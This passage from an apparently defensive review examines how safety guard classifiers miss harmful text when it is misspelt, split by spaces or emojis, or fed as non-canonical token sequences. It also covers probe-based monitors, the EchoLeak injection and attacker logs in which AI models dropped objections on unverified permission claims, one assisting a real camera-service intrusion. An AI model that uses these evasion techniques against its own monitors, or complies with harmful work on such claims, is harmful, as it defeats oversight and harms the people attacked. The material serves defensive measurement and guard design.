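The smallest classifier lost the least. Krasnodębska and colleagues attribute its strength to specialisation in Polish, which may help a model of any size handle damaged words. The tokenisers and architectures also differ, so either could have contributed. HerBERT's results also raise doubt about simply adding data. When the researchers trained it on a much larger set that included machine translations, its score on clean text rose slightly to 0.935, but its score on text with errors fell to 0.879.

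Larger guards aren't reliably better on unaltered text either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 62.4% accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma and 54.7% for the 9-billion version. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3 also scored higher than the larger one. All ten guards that the paper compared on published and newly written prompts did worse on the new ones. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion version had the highest overall accuracy but also the largest drop, at 57.2 points. This looks like a limit of training, because the guards appear to have learned the wording of familiar tests better than the meaning.

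The one striking result in favour of large guards comes from Li and colleagues' study, in which Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, flagged about 95% of the inputs it screened. However, the study tested no small guard for comparison. Overall, the evidence that training matters is much stronger than the evidence that size does.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes a guard's tokeniser, training and size one at a time. An experiment that did so would first train one small encoder design from scratch three times on the same text, once each with BPE, WordPiece and Unigram, keeping the vocabulary size and text clean-up the same. Each copy would then learn to classify from the same labelled examples. Next, the researchers would keep one tokeniser and train guards of, say, 20 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. To separate the effects of size and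 training, they would train each guard with and without misspelt text, including both harmless and harmful examples.

With the guards' false-positive rates matched, they would alter only attacks that all the guards had caught and measure end-to-end success. The two views predict different results:

| Comparison | If the tokeniser is the main cause | If training and size are the main causes |
|---|---|---|
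| Different tokenisers, same size and data | Large differences, with the fewest misses for Unigram when letters appear in front of words | Small differences |
| Larger guards, same tokeniser and data | Misses stay about as common | Misses become steadily rarer |
| Misspelt text added to training, same tokeniser and size | A modest improvement, mainly on the changes included | A large improvement that extends to other changes |
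| Synonyms in place of altered spelling | Few misses | Many misses in small or poorly trained guards |

Each training run would need to be repeated from several random starts. Chance alone produced a 17-point difference between results when Mistral was given preference training, and variation that large would hide many of the differences of interest. The researchers would also have to decide what "the same data" means, since the amount of text in a token varies between tokenisers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their models on about 100 billion tokens, which came to 278 gigabytes of text with one tokeniser and 471 with another. They retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the difference in the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness.

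The comparison of tokenisers is unlikely to be too expensive, since each of the 14 TokSuite models was more than ten times the size of the larger Llama Prompt Guard 2. It may well show large differences between tokenisers among the smallest guards, which shrink as the guards grow or are trained on more misspelt text. The choice of tokeniser would then matter most to developers who need a very fast guard and can't use a larger one.

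## Whether a shared tokeniser closes the gap

Sharing a tokeniser with the guarded model does not by itself stop a guard from missing altered text. The guard's verdict on "slottery" depends only on the guard, so it is the same whichever model the guard protects. An attack succeeds end to end only if the guard misses the text and the guarded model acts on it, and a shared tokeniser can only help with the second condition. If both models receive "slot" + "tery", a text that confuses the guard may also confuse the guarded model, which then can't carry out the request.

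The prediction therefore depends on the two models interpreting the same tokens equally well. It fails if the guard passes a harmful token sequence that the guarded model still interprets correctly and acts on.

### The many splits of one word

Llama 3's tokeniser always turns "penguin" into "p" + "enguin", so this is the word's canonical tokenisation. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, point out that "peng" + "uin" spells the same word with entries from the same vocabulary. The tokeniser never outputs this non-canonical sequence for "penguin", but a program that writes token IDs directly can feed it to the model.

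Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the valid tokenisations of a text x as all the token sequences t that decode to it:

T(x) = {t : decode(t) = x}.

If every substring is in the vocabulary, "cat" has four tokenisations: "cat", "c" + "at", "ca" + "t" and "c" + "a" + "t". As with "slottery", each gap between letters can be split or not, so a word of n letters has 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenisations. "Penguin" has 2⁶ = 64, of which 63 are non-canonical. Real vocabularies allow fewer, but the number still grows very fast. A string of 30 letters has up to 2²⁹, over half a billion.

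Models learn almost entirely from canonical sequences, but they can also understand some non-canonical ones. Geh and colleagues tested this on three chat models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 15 multiple-choice questions, such as how many eggs are in a carton of a dozen. They measured a split's distance from the canonical one by counting the tokens that appear only in the new split, so "peng" + "uin" has a distance of 2. They sampled 128 splits at each distance. Splits close to the canonical one did little harm to accuracy, which fell gradually as the distance grew.

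*Broken Tokens?* (2025) also found that robustness declines with distance, and that stronger models tend to be more robust. It traces the robustness to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests. Models without this training also grasped the meaning, but they treated the odd tokens as misspellings, imitated them and gradually produced nonsense.

That work dealt with English, but Ghosh and Jyothi tested three chat models on non-canonical tokenisations of six question sets in 27 languages. With random splits instead of canonical tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its average score, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Splitting everything into single characters raised these losses to 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%. Scores fell comparatively little in English and more in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. The study didn't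 test safety classifiers, but a guard built from one of these models may well handle unfamiliar splits just as unevenly.

### Two guards with their chat models' tokenisers

Geh and colleagues also tested this prediction. They chose non-canonical tokenisations of harmful requests for their effect on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, then gave the Llama 3 sequences to Llama Guard and the Gemma 2 sequences to ShieldGemma. Each guard comes from the same family as its chat model and, they report, shares its tokeniser. This fits the later versions of Llama Guard. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on another guard, lists Llama 3 as the base of Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3.1 as the base of Llama Guard 3, but Meta built the first version on Llama 2.

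The requests came from three public collections. The bypass rates below cover all harmful requests, so the last column shows the net percentage drop in how many the guard caught, as in the comparison of Hackett and colleagues' six guards.

| Guard | Collection (requests) | Bypass rate, canonical | Bypass rate, non-canonical | Catches lost on balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AdvBench (520) | 3.3% | 16.2% | 13% |
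| Llama Guard | Malicious (100) | 9.0% | 16.0% | 8% |
| Llama Guard | Masterkey (45) | 33.3% | 55.6% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench (520) | 53.3% | 63.3% | 21% |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious (100) | 79.0% | 86.0% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma | Masterkey (45) | 80.0% | 86.7% | 33% |

Of the 665 requests, Llama Guard missed 84 of the 624 it had originally caught, and ShieldGemma missed 62 of its 273. ShieldGemma's bypass rates are high mostly because it caught few requests to begin with, and its 33% rates are based on 21 and 9 caught requests. The letters of each request stayed the same, so only the token boundaries can explain the change.

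The chat models, meanwhile, became more compliant. On AdvBench, an automated judge gave the highest harmfulness score to 1.1% of Llama 3's replies to canonical tokens and 23.7% of its replies to non-canonical ones. For Gemma 2, the share rose from 0.6% to 6.1%. The same tokens weakened the guard but left the chat model able to understand and answer, so the strong form of the prediction is wrong.

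It is harder to say how often both failures hit the same request, because Geh and colleagues report the guards and the chat models separately. If the two were independent, a Llama Guard and Llama 3 pair would fail end to end on

0.162 × 0.237 ≈ 0.038,

or about 4% of AdvBench requests. Without the change, the same calculation gives 0.04%. The true figure could lie on either side of 4%, though requests that the guard blocks can't succeed, so no more than 16% of them could.

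Llama Guard still caught 84% of the AdvBench requests, though an attacker who also tuned the sequences against the guard would probably do better, since these were chosen only for the chat model. Hackett and colleagues' character changes made Meta's first Prompt Guard miss a far larger share of the attacks it had previously caught. But those changes altered the text itself, and the two guards differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show that the shared tokeniser caused Llama Guard's smaller loss.

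Results on harmless questions suggest that Llama Guard's training contributes to the gap. Llama Guard gave harmful questions an average probability of being unsafe of 0.91 with canonical tokens and 0.84 with non-canonical ones. The averages for harmless questions were 0.02 and 0.03. When Geh and colleagues instead surrounded harmless questions with the wording of three well-known jailbreaks, the average rose to between 0.38 and 0.95. They infer that Llama Guard may have learned from familiar jailbreaks and flags their wording, which non-canonical tokens do not add.

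### Token IDs and text

All of this requires control over token IDs, which most services don't give users. Someone who types "penguin" into a chat window sends seven letters, and the tokeniser splits them into "p" + "enguin" without letting the sender choose another split. If the guard and the guarded model share a tokeniser and both start from the text, they receive the same canonical sequence. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that a text-only interface blocks their attack.

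A laboratory can test whether text could produce a given token sequence by turning the sequence into text and tokenising it again. The sequence is reachable if

encode(decode(t)) = t.

The token sequence "peng" + "uin" fails because it becomes "p" + "enguin" when its text is tokenised again, and every other non-canonical sequence fails in the same way. Many other attacks also search among token sequences, but they look for new text to add to a request. Tokenising that text can reproduce the sequence the search found, and researchers usually check whether it does.

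*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing language models, reports a gap in these checks. Earlier tools tokenised the added text on its own, while a hosted model's tokeniser processes the whole conversation. Suppose a message ends in "sun" and the added text begins with "flower". Each part may survive the round trip from tokens to text and back on its own, but the tokeniser may merge them into the single token "sunflower", so the model never receives the sequence that worked in testing. In 3,000 runs of one attack, with 750,000 candidate texts, checking the whole conversation caught 2% more unreachable sequences than existing tools, and 94% of the runs contained some. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older checks were unreachable.

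With this and other corrections to how it handles tokens, the same toolbox raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, because faulty tokenisation had been making attacks fail that could have worked. Such attacks are therefore no weaker than researchers had thought.

Attackers who run an open model on their own computers control the token IDs, but they can also leave out the guard. The risk is to services that accept token IDs from users and screen them. Such a service can turn the IDs back into text and tokenise it again before either model receives it, but this may change a legitimate sequence. In Gemma 2's vocabulary, for instance, two different IDs both stand for the letter q.

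Non-canonical sequences can also arise without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi note that developers sometimes remove entries from a vocabulary or replace a tokeniser after a model's main training. If a developer deleted "enguin" from a guard's vocabulary to save memory, the guard would receive "penguin" as a token sequence it had rarely or never seen, while the chat model still received "p" + "enguin". Two models from the same family can therefore tokenise the same text differently, so a developer who relies on a shared tokeniser has to compare the actual token sequences.

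### Judges and broken words

An attacker with text-only access has to change the letters, as in "slottery" for "lottery". The changed text has its own canonical tokenisation, which both models receive if they share a tokeniser. Whether sharing helps depends on how well each model interprets those tokens.

In *Emoji Attack*, first posted in 2024, Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) found an early sign that guards can be worse than the models they protect at reading altered text. They tested judges, language models that assess whether a chat model's reply is harmful, by breaking up words in 1,432 harmful replies with spaces or emojis. The table gives the share of replies that each judge called unsafe. The first four judges are open safety models, and the others are general commercial models instructed to grade replies.

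| Judge | Words intact | Words split by spaces | Words split by emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% | 9.2% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% |

The open judges missed more harmful replies when words were split, while GPT-4, Gemini and Claude hardly changed. GPT-3.5 flagged far more. The strange spacing itself may have triggered the flags, in which case GPT-3.5 would probably have flagged harmless replies with the same spacing too. Emojis are a less clean test of splitting than spaces, because they add meaning as well as breaking up words.

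Llama Guard 2 is the most relevant of these judges because Meta built it on Llama 3. It lost 6.7 percentage points to spaces alone. It would miss the same text in front of Llama 3, so the shared tokeniser would help only if Llama 3 couldn't understand the split text either. A developer can't count on that, because the chat models that Li and colleagues attacked, including Llama-3.1-8B, sometimes answered requests broken up by spaces.

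Wei and colleagues also report that commercial judges are vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker. They instructed GPT-3.5 to use emojis in its replies to four kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4 flagged 77.5% of the replies, down from 84.1%, and Claude flagged 47.3%, down from 59.2%, while DeepSeek flagged slightly more than before. However, the judges were grading newly written replies, and the instruction to insert emojis may have made these less harmful or less coherent, so part of the fall could reflect correct judgement.

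Those commercial models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. Among open guards, Llama Guard 3 is more encouraging. It did well in Li and colleagues' study and comes from the same Llama 3.1 family as one of the models under attack, but its training may have helped it as much as its tokeniser did.

### Classifiers that read the guarded model's activity

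A safety classifier can work without a tokeniser of its own. A small classifier called a probe can take as input a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

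The probe joins the activations from all layers into one list ψ. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = W · ψ + b.

A higher z means a higher probability of harm. In training, the probe classifies text by the average of z over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token can't easily trigger it. If one token scored 8 and the other 15 scored −1 each, the average would be (8 − 15) ÷ 16 ≈ −0.44, on the harmless side of zero. The training also puts most weight on the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. An exchange that turns harmful late is labelled harmful as a whole, and without this weighting the probe would learn to classify its harmless beginning as harmful too.

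A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the guarded model has already produced. Applying it to 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe reads activations that the guarded model computes from its own tokens, so the two can't split a word differently, clean up the text differently or process different amounts of it. Even a non-canonical sequence written directly as token IDs reaches both. If the guarded model interprets "slot" + "tery" as a lottery, its activations may also carry that meaning, which the probe can use without deciphering the fragments itself.

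Anthropic's published results are good, though none of the tests varied the tokenisation. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, and set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than a very small separate classifier and nearly matched one made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model. Its attack success rate was about 1.4% with all layers, and it did worse with fewer. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

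The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than either alone. The full system therefore combines them. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a Haiku classifier. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a trial on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

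Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack it. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is about a quarter of the old one, but it comes from a single event. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if these arose independently, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers' skill and effort may also have differed between the campaigns, so the improvement is plausible but not certain.

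A probe can still misjudge a text even when it receives the same tokens as the guarded model. If its training examples contain few broken words, the activations for "slot" + "tery" may look unlike anything it has learned to flag. Li and colleagues found that broken words also weaken refusals within a single model, and whatever weakens the model's recognition of a harmful request could also weaken the signal that reaches the probe. The design offers some protection because the probe keeps checking as the model replies, and the harm may become clear once the reply begins.

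The separate classifier in Anthropic's system brings back some of the mismatch problem, because it is a different model from the one it guards. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the two share a tokeniser. If the probe scores an altered text at 2, but the classifier's tokenisation leads it to score the same text at −2, the combined score is only 0.2. A text that the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

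Some attacks do not depend on token boundaries, so a shared tokeniser would not stop them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past them by scattering a request through a long, innocent text or having the model reply in code words. Two attacks that combined such tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker, lowering Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Anthropic responded by having its classifiers judge each reply together with its prompt.

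## How often attackers exploit tokenisation in practice

Laboratory bypass rates describe what happens once a researcher has altered a text and sent it to a guard. They leave open how often attackers alter text outside the laboratory, and how often an altered text that gets through does any harm. The number of harmful cases depends on all three quantities:

harmful cases = attempts × share that the guard passes × share of passed texts that cause harm.

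Suppose a safety classifier passes 80% of altered texts and 5% of those cause harm. Ten attempts a month would then cause 0.4 harmful cases, and 10,000 would cause 400, but the bypass rate measured in a laboratory would be 80% in both cases. Evidence on attempts and harm is much scarcer than evidence on bypass rates, and most of it suggests that attackers usually get what they want in plain words.

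### Plain claims in attackers' own logs

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs and other files from attackers' computers. These computers ran AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

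Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate disguises. Attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. They also claimed to own the computers they were attacking, described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws), or split a risky job across several sessions. One wrote a standing permission into the assistant's memory so that it applied to every later session. The operators of an attack toolkit called Hephaestus used neutral verbs in their instructions. All of these methods change a request's context or wording, and none depends on altered spelling.

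In one log, an assistant objected to a bulk-mailing plan as "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up. The operator then claimed that the addresses came from users of his own site, and the assistant dropped its objection. Another operator described work against live surveillance-camera services as a security contest. This plain claim led to a real intrusion, in which the assistant found a way to play the recordings without an account. Google Cloud describes a similar approach by a group it tracks as UNC2814, which told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor.

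The logs cover writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for security flaws. Talos gives the number of sessions for some attackers, such as 64 for one and five for another, but no total, so the logs can't be used to calculate a rate. Attackers careless enough to expose their files may also be less likely than others to use subtle methods. Many of the requests had a plausible innocent explanation. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they have to support professional security researchers. Claiming to have permission would probably work less well for a request that has no everyday professional use.

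Talos describes models that refused or complied, but doesn't mention a separate guard in front of them. A log on an attacker's computer contains the attacker's prompts and the assistant's actions, but it wouldn't normally record the verdict of a classifier on the provider's servers. The analysis is therefore strong evidence that these attackers could persuade an assistant without disguising their words, but weak evidence of what they do when a guard blocks them. Some may switch to another model. One attacker did this when a model pushed back, and the uncensored replacement did the work.

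EchoLeak, an exploit that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an e-mail, got past a deployed classifier with careful wording. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) explain in *SoK* that the e-mail addressed its instructions to the human recipient instead of the assistant and phrased them as routine steps. They list no disguised text among its methods.

### Guards that miss unaltered text

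Against many guards, an attacker may not need careful wording either. Of the five guards in Kanwat's test, Qwen3Guard missed the smallest share of unaltered harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed the largest. The last column of the table shows the number of texts divided by the number missed.

| Guard | Harmful texts | Missed unaltered | Miss rate | Texts per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 600 | 64 | 10.7% | 9.4 |
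| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 600 | 226 | 37.7% | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 200 | 87 | 43.5% | 2.3 |
| Shieldstral, 3 billion | 600 | 300 | 50.0% | 2.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 600 | 432 | 72.0% | 1.4 |

Someone who sent ShieldGemma two of these texts at random would usually get at least one past it. Even Qwen3Guard would have a 43% chance of missing at least one of five random texts (1 − 0.893⁵). An attacker who wants the answer to one particular question has worse odds, because different wordings of that question tend to pass or fail together. The guarded model may also refuse whatever the guard lets through.

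This argument weakens as guards improve. If an alteration got half of the otherwise caught texts past any guard, it would raise ShieldGemma's miss rate from 72% to 86%, but Qwen3Guard's from 11% to 55%. Attackers gain the most from altering text when a guard catches nearly all unaltered harmful text, so if alterations are rare now, they may become more common.

### Counts of disguised text

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of instructions that website owners had planted in live pages to mislead AI systems. Social engineering, such as false claims of authority, accounted for 85.2% of the methods. Attempts to break out of a page's data format accounted for 7.0%, and commands in several languages for 2.1%. Everything else, including all altered spellings and invisible characters, accounted for at most 5.7%.

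One scam page used several methods from that small remainder. It advertised military glasses and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advert. Its makers put invisible characters between letters, replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and split commands across parts of the page. Their apparent target was an automated ad reviewer, which does much the same job as a guard. They labelled the attempts as numbered layers, which suggests that they used every method they knew instead of targeting a particular tokeniser. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a working ad reviewer, but the page is good evidence that some criminals try altered characters.

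Damianakis and Psounis provide the widest comparison. They used a language model to label attack texts by method, and one of them checked 300 of the results by hand. Their category for disguised text covers eight techniques: altering characters, encoding, translation, rewording, writing a request as code, splitting it into pieces, burying it in noise and adding meaningless strings. Most of these have little to do with how a tokeniser cuts a word. Damianakis and Psounis applied the category to attacks from 13 benchmarks (standard test sets), a public competition called LLMail-Inject and 13 publicly disclosed incidents. In the table, a template is an attack text without the particular request it carries.

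| Source | Material | Total examined | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Attackers' prompt logs | Not stated | No sophisticated encoding found |
| Unit 42 | Instructions in live web pages | Not stated | 1.8% garbled text, 1.8% commands split between parts of a page |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Disclosed incidents, 2024 to 2026 | 13 | 1, or 2 with known variants |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Benchmark attacks | 4,663 templates | 5.4% |
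| Damianakis and Psounis | Competition attacks | 4,000 templates, a random sample | 69% |

None of these counts isolates tokenisation. The competition figure could consist mostly of rewording and translation, or mostly of altered letters. Unit 42's "garbled text" means odd punctuation and broken phrasing, which might not move a token boundary inside an important word. Only one of the 13 incidents has a variant that clearly involves characters, an attack on GitHub Copilot with added invisible Unicode. Thirteen incidents are also too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if they were a random sample, one case in 13 would be consistent with a true share from under 1% to about 36%.

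The gap between 5.4% and 69% is the best evidence that disguise is more common than it appears from the logs and web pages. Competitors in LLMail-Inject tried to make a simulated e-mail assistant obey instructions hidden in a message. The defences included classifiers, and competitors could revise a message after it failed. Many people who plant instructions in web pages, by contrast, don't know what will read the page and never learn whether the instruction worked. Attackers may well start to disguise their text once they can see that a guard has blocked it.

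Competitors also lose little by failing, so they send many messages that a criminal might not bother with. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their aim. The 69% figure describes what competitors tried, whether or not it worked. In the benchmarks, only 4 of the 252 disguised templates relied on disguise alone. The others combined it with methods such as a direct command to drop earlier instructions.

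### Altered text that escapes the counts

People who think the danger is greater than these counts suggest point out that a successful evasion leaves no alert. If a guard misses an altered text, its records show an ordinary message that passed. A company that studies only its blocked messages will therefore find too few altered ones. Suppose a guard receives 1,000 attacks, 200 of them altered, and catches 90% of the plain ones but only 20% of the altered ones:

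- plain attacks blocked: 800 × 0.9 = 720
- altered attacks blocked: 200 × 0.2 = 40

Altered texts make up 20% of the attacks but only about 5% of the alerts (40 of 760). Unit 42 acknowledges the related problem that defenders have limited visibility of the techniques that succeed.

Searches of the web have a similar bias, because they usually look for known phrases in normal spelling. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. A plain search for "lottery ticket" would find "slottery ticket", which still contains the phrase, but would miss "lottery sticket" and "lot-tery ticket". A page with altered spelling would appear in the results only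 if it also contained one of the phrases unaltered.

Other searches also started with known patterns. Google's security researchers looked for these patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that their source held two to three billion pages a month and that they left out social media. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live cases found by searching for phrases such as "If you are an LLM".

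Such narrow searches are practical because a search that also accepted misspellings would return many more harmless pages for somebody to sort through. Google found that most of the suspicious text came from teaching material, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for exact phrases and still had to discard 57% of their matches.

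Attackers may also get past a guard by accident, because a typo can break up a word that the guard relies on. A misspelling such as "lottrey" may be an attempt at evasion, but it is far more often a slip. Talos noted one attacker's typos and took them as a sign of inexperience. A count of deliberate evasions would leave out accidental ones, although the guard fails in the same way.

Automated attackers don't need to know anything about tokenisers, because a program can try many small changes to a text and keep whatever works. Submissions to the two competitions succeeded 2% of the time. At that rate, 100 independent variants would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Variants of one text tend to fail together, so the real chance is lower, though still higher than for a single attempt. Google's researchers expect attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated because attackers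 have begun to automate their operations with AI agents at lower cost. They also found 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

Injections found on the web show little sign of automated variation so far. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, although searching for known phrases favours familiar wording. Most of these injections would also have achieved little. In 5,200 trials, 13 models followed the planted instructions at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when also given its structure.

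Some catalogues instead make attacks look more common than they are. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, lists the TokenBreak attack of Schulz and colleagues as an incident, but the entry names no attacker or victim because the event was HiddenLayer's own research. PointGuard defines its exploitability score by whether anyone actively exploits a threat or has only demonstrated it in a laboratory, yet it gives TokenBreak 8 out of 10 because the changes are easy to make and automate. Several of the 13 incidents that Damianakis and Psounis studied, including EchoLeak, have numbers in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which records flaws whether or not an attacker has used them.

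The objections about missing alerts and narrow searches are sound, so a low count can't establish that the rate is low, though the objections aren't evidence that it is high. Apart from the scam page and the Copilot variant, the evidence for altered characters comes from laboratories and possibly a competition.

### A measurement that would give a rate

A company that runs a guard could measure how often attackers exploit tokenisation in its own traffic, but outside researchers seldom have suitable data. For example, Damianakis and Psounis note that the raw logs of Gandalf, a prompt-injection game run by the security company Lakera, contain more than 40 million submissions but remain private.

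The company would draw a random sample of messages that the guard had passed and clean up a copy of each by normalising the Unicode, deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters, closing up spaced-out words and correcting the spelling. Only the spelling correction would repair "slottery". The guard would score the cleaned copies at its usual threshold, and people would review every message whose verdict changed from pass to block. Since the reviewers would be reading private messages, the company would have to restrict access and publish only totals.

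There would be fewer messages to review than one might expect. A guard normally gives identical text an identical score, so the company can ignore every message that the clean-up left unchanged. Take a sample of a million passed messages, with invented results:

| Step | Messages |
|---|---|
| Passed by the guard and sampled | 1,000,000 |
| Changed by the clean-up and scored again | 30,000 |
| Blocked after the clean-up | 300 |
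| Harmful, according to the reviewers | 60 |
| Harmful and apparently altered on purpose | 20 |

The other 240 blocked messages are false positives, which can occur when the spelling correction turns an unusual surname into an alarming word. The guard did miss the 40 harmful messages with accidental typing errors, but these were not deliberate evasions, so the rate of deliberate evasion is 20 per million passed messages.

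The reviewers would have to look at where the changes fall to separate deliberate changes from slips. In "lottery ticket for my uncle", a careless typist should misspell "uncle" about as often as "lottery", whereas an attacker would alter the word the guard relies on. Stronger evidence of a deliberate change is the same account sending an altered copy of a plain message a few minutes after the guard blocks it.

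Passed messages include only the evasions that worked. To count attempts, the company would also look for altered text among the messages that the guard blocked in the same period. If it found 30 there that matched the sample, the guard would have missed 20 of 50 attempts, or 40%. If the guarded model's replies showed that it had complied with 3 of those 20 messages, the end-to-end success rate would be 3 out of 50, or 6%. Any harm after that happens outside the conversation, though records of an agent's actions would help to trace it. Axios reports that Biasini already urges companies to log what AI agents do on their networks.

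Estimating the rate of a rare event requires a large sample. If the company finds 20 cases in a million messages, the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 31 per million. If it finds none in n messages, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Finding none in 10,000 messages would therefore rule out only rates above about 300 per million, while finding none in a million would rule out rates above about 3 per million. Scoring this much traffic is feasible, since Anthropic tried its probe-based system on a month of real traffic.

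The result would still be too low, because the clean-up won't repair every alteration and the guard may miss some texts even after repair. To estimate the shortfall, the company could add 100 altered harmful texts that the guard is known to miss to the sample, without telling the reviewers. If the procedure found 80 of them, a measured rate of 20 per million would be corrected to 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 per million. This correction assumes that real attackers use alterations like the planted ones, so it can't account for methods that nobody has thought to plant.

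These figures would cover altered text in general. To isolate tokenisation mismatches, the company would run both tokenisers on each confirmed case and select those where the guard's tokeniser splits a word that the guarded model's tokeniser keeps whole. It would then restore only that word and score the message again. If the guard now blocked the message, the split word had been necessary for the miss.

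## Which defences work and what they cost

If attackers rarely alter their text, nearly every message that a defence processes comes from a harmless user. Suppose a million messages include 100 altered prompts, and a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- true alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- false alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in a hundred alerts is correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only 90 of the other 999,900 messages, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

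Guards that look for all kinds of harmful text have a milder version of this problem. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, cites figures from real user traffic in which a few percent of messages were harmful. 77.7% of the alerts from Bielik Guard, another Polish classifier, were correct, compared with 11.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard. Deliberately altered text is probably much rarer than harmful text in general, so a filter for it needs a far lower false-positive rate.

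The effect of a false alert depends on what the system does with flagged messages. Blocking them all would stop 10,000 harmless ones. If the filter instead sends flagged messages to a slower check that clears 99% of the harmless ones and still flags 90% of the altered ones, 100 false alerts and 81 true ones remain. The slower check processes only about 1% of the traffic. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a larger classifier saves computation in the same way.

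### Cleaning up the text before the guard

Normalisation helps with characters that the guard's tokeniser handles badly, such as look-alike letters and invisible characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, describes a typical sequence, which takes almost no time. The normaliser replaces look-alike letters using a table, converts curly quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, and removes accents. It then deletes invisible formatting characters and reduces each run of spaces to a single space.

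Górski and colleagues tested a clean-up that also rejoins spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves numbers, web addresses and e-mail addresses alone, because otherwise "room 101" might become "room lol". They altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways. The scores below are F1 averaged over five harm categories, and the score on unaltered text was 0.496.

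| Change to the text | F1 without / with clean-up | Verdicts changed without / with clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 / 0.496 | 5.5% / 0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 / 0.471 | 7.1% / 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 / 0.485 | 10.0% / 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 / 0.476 | 14.6% / 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 / 0.486 | 2.6% / 2.6% |
| Several changes at once | 0.343 / 0.426 | 12.4% / 7.8% |
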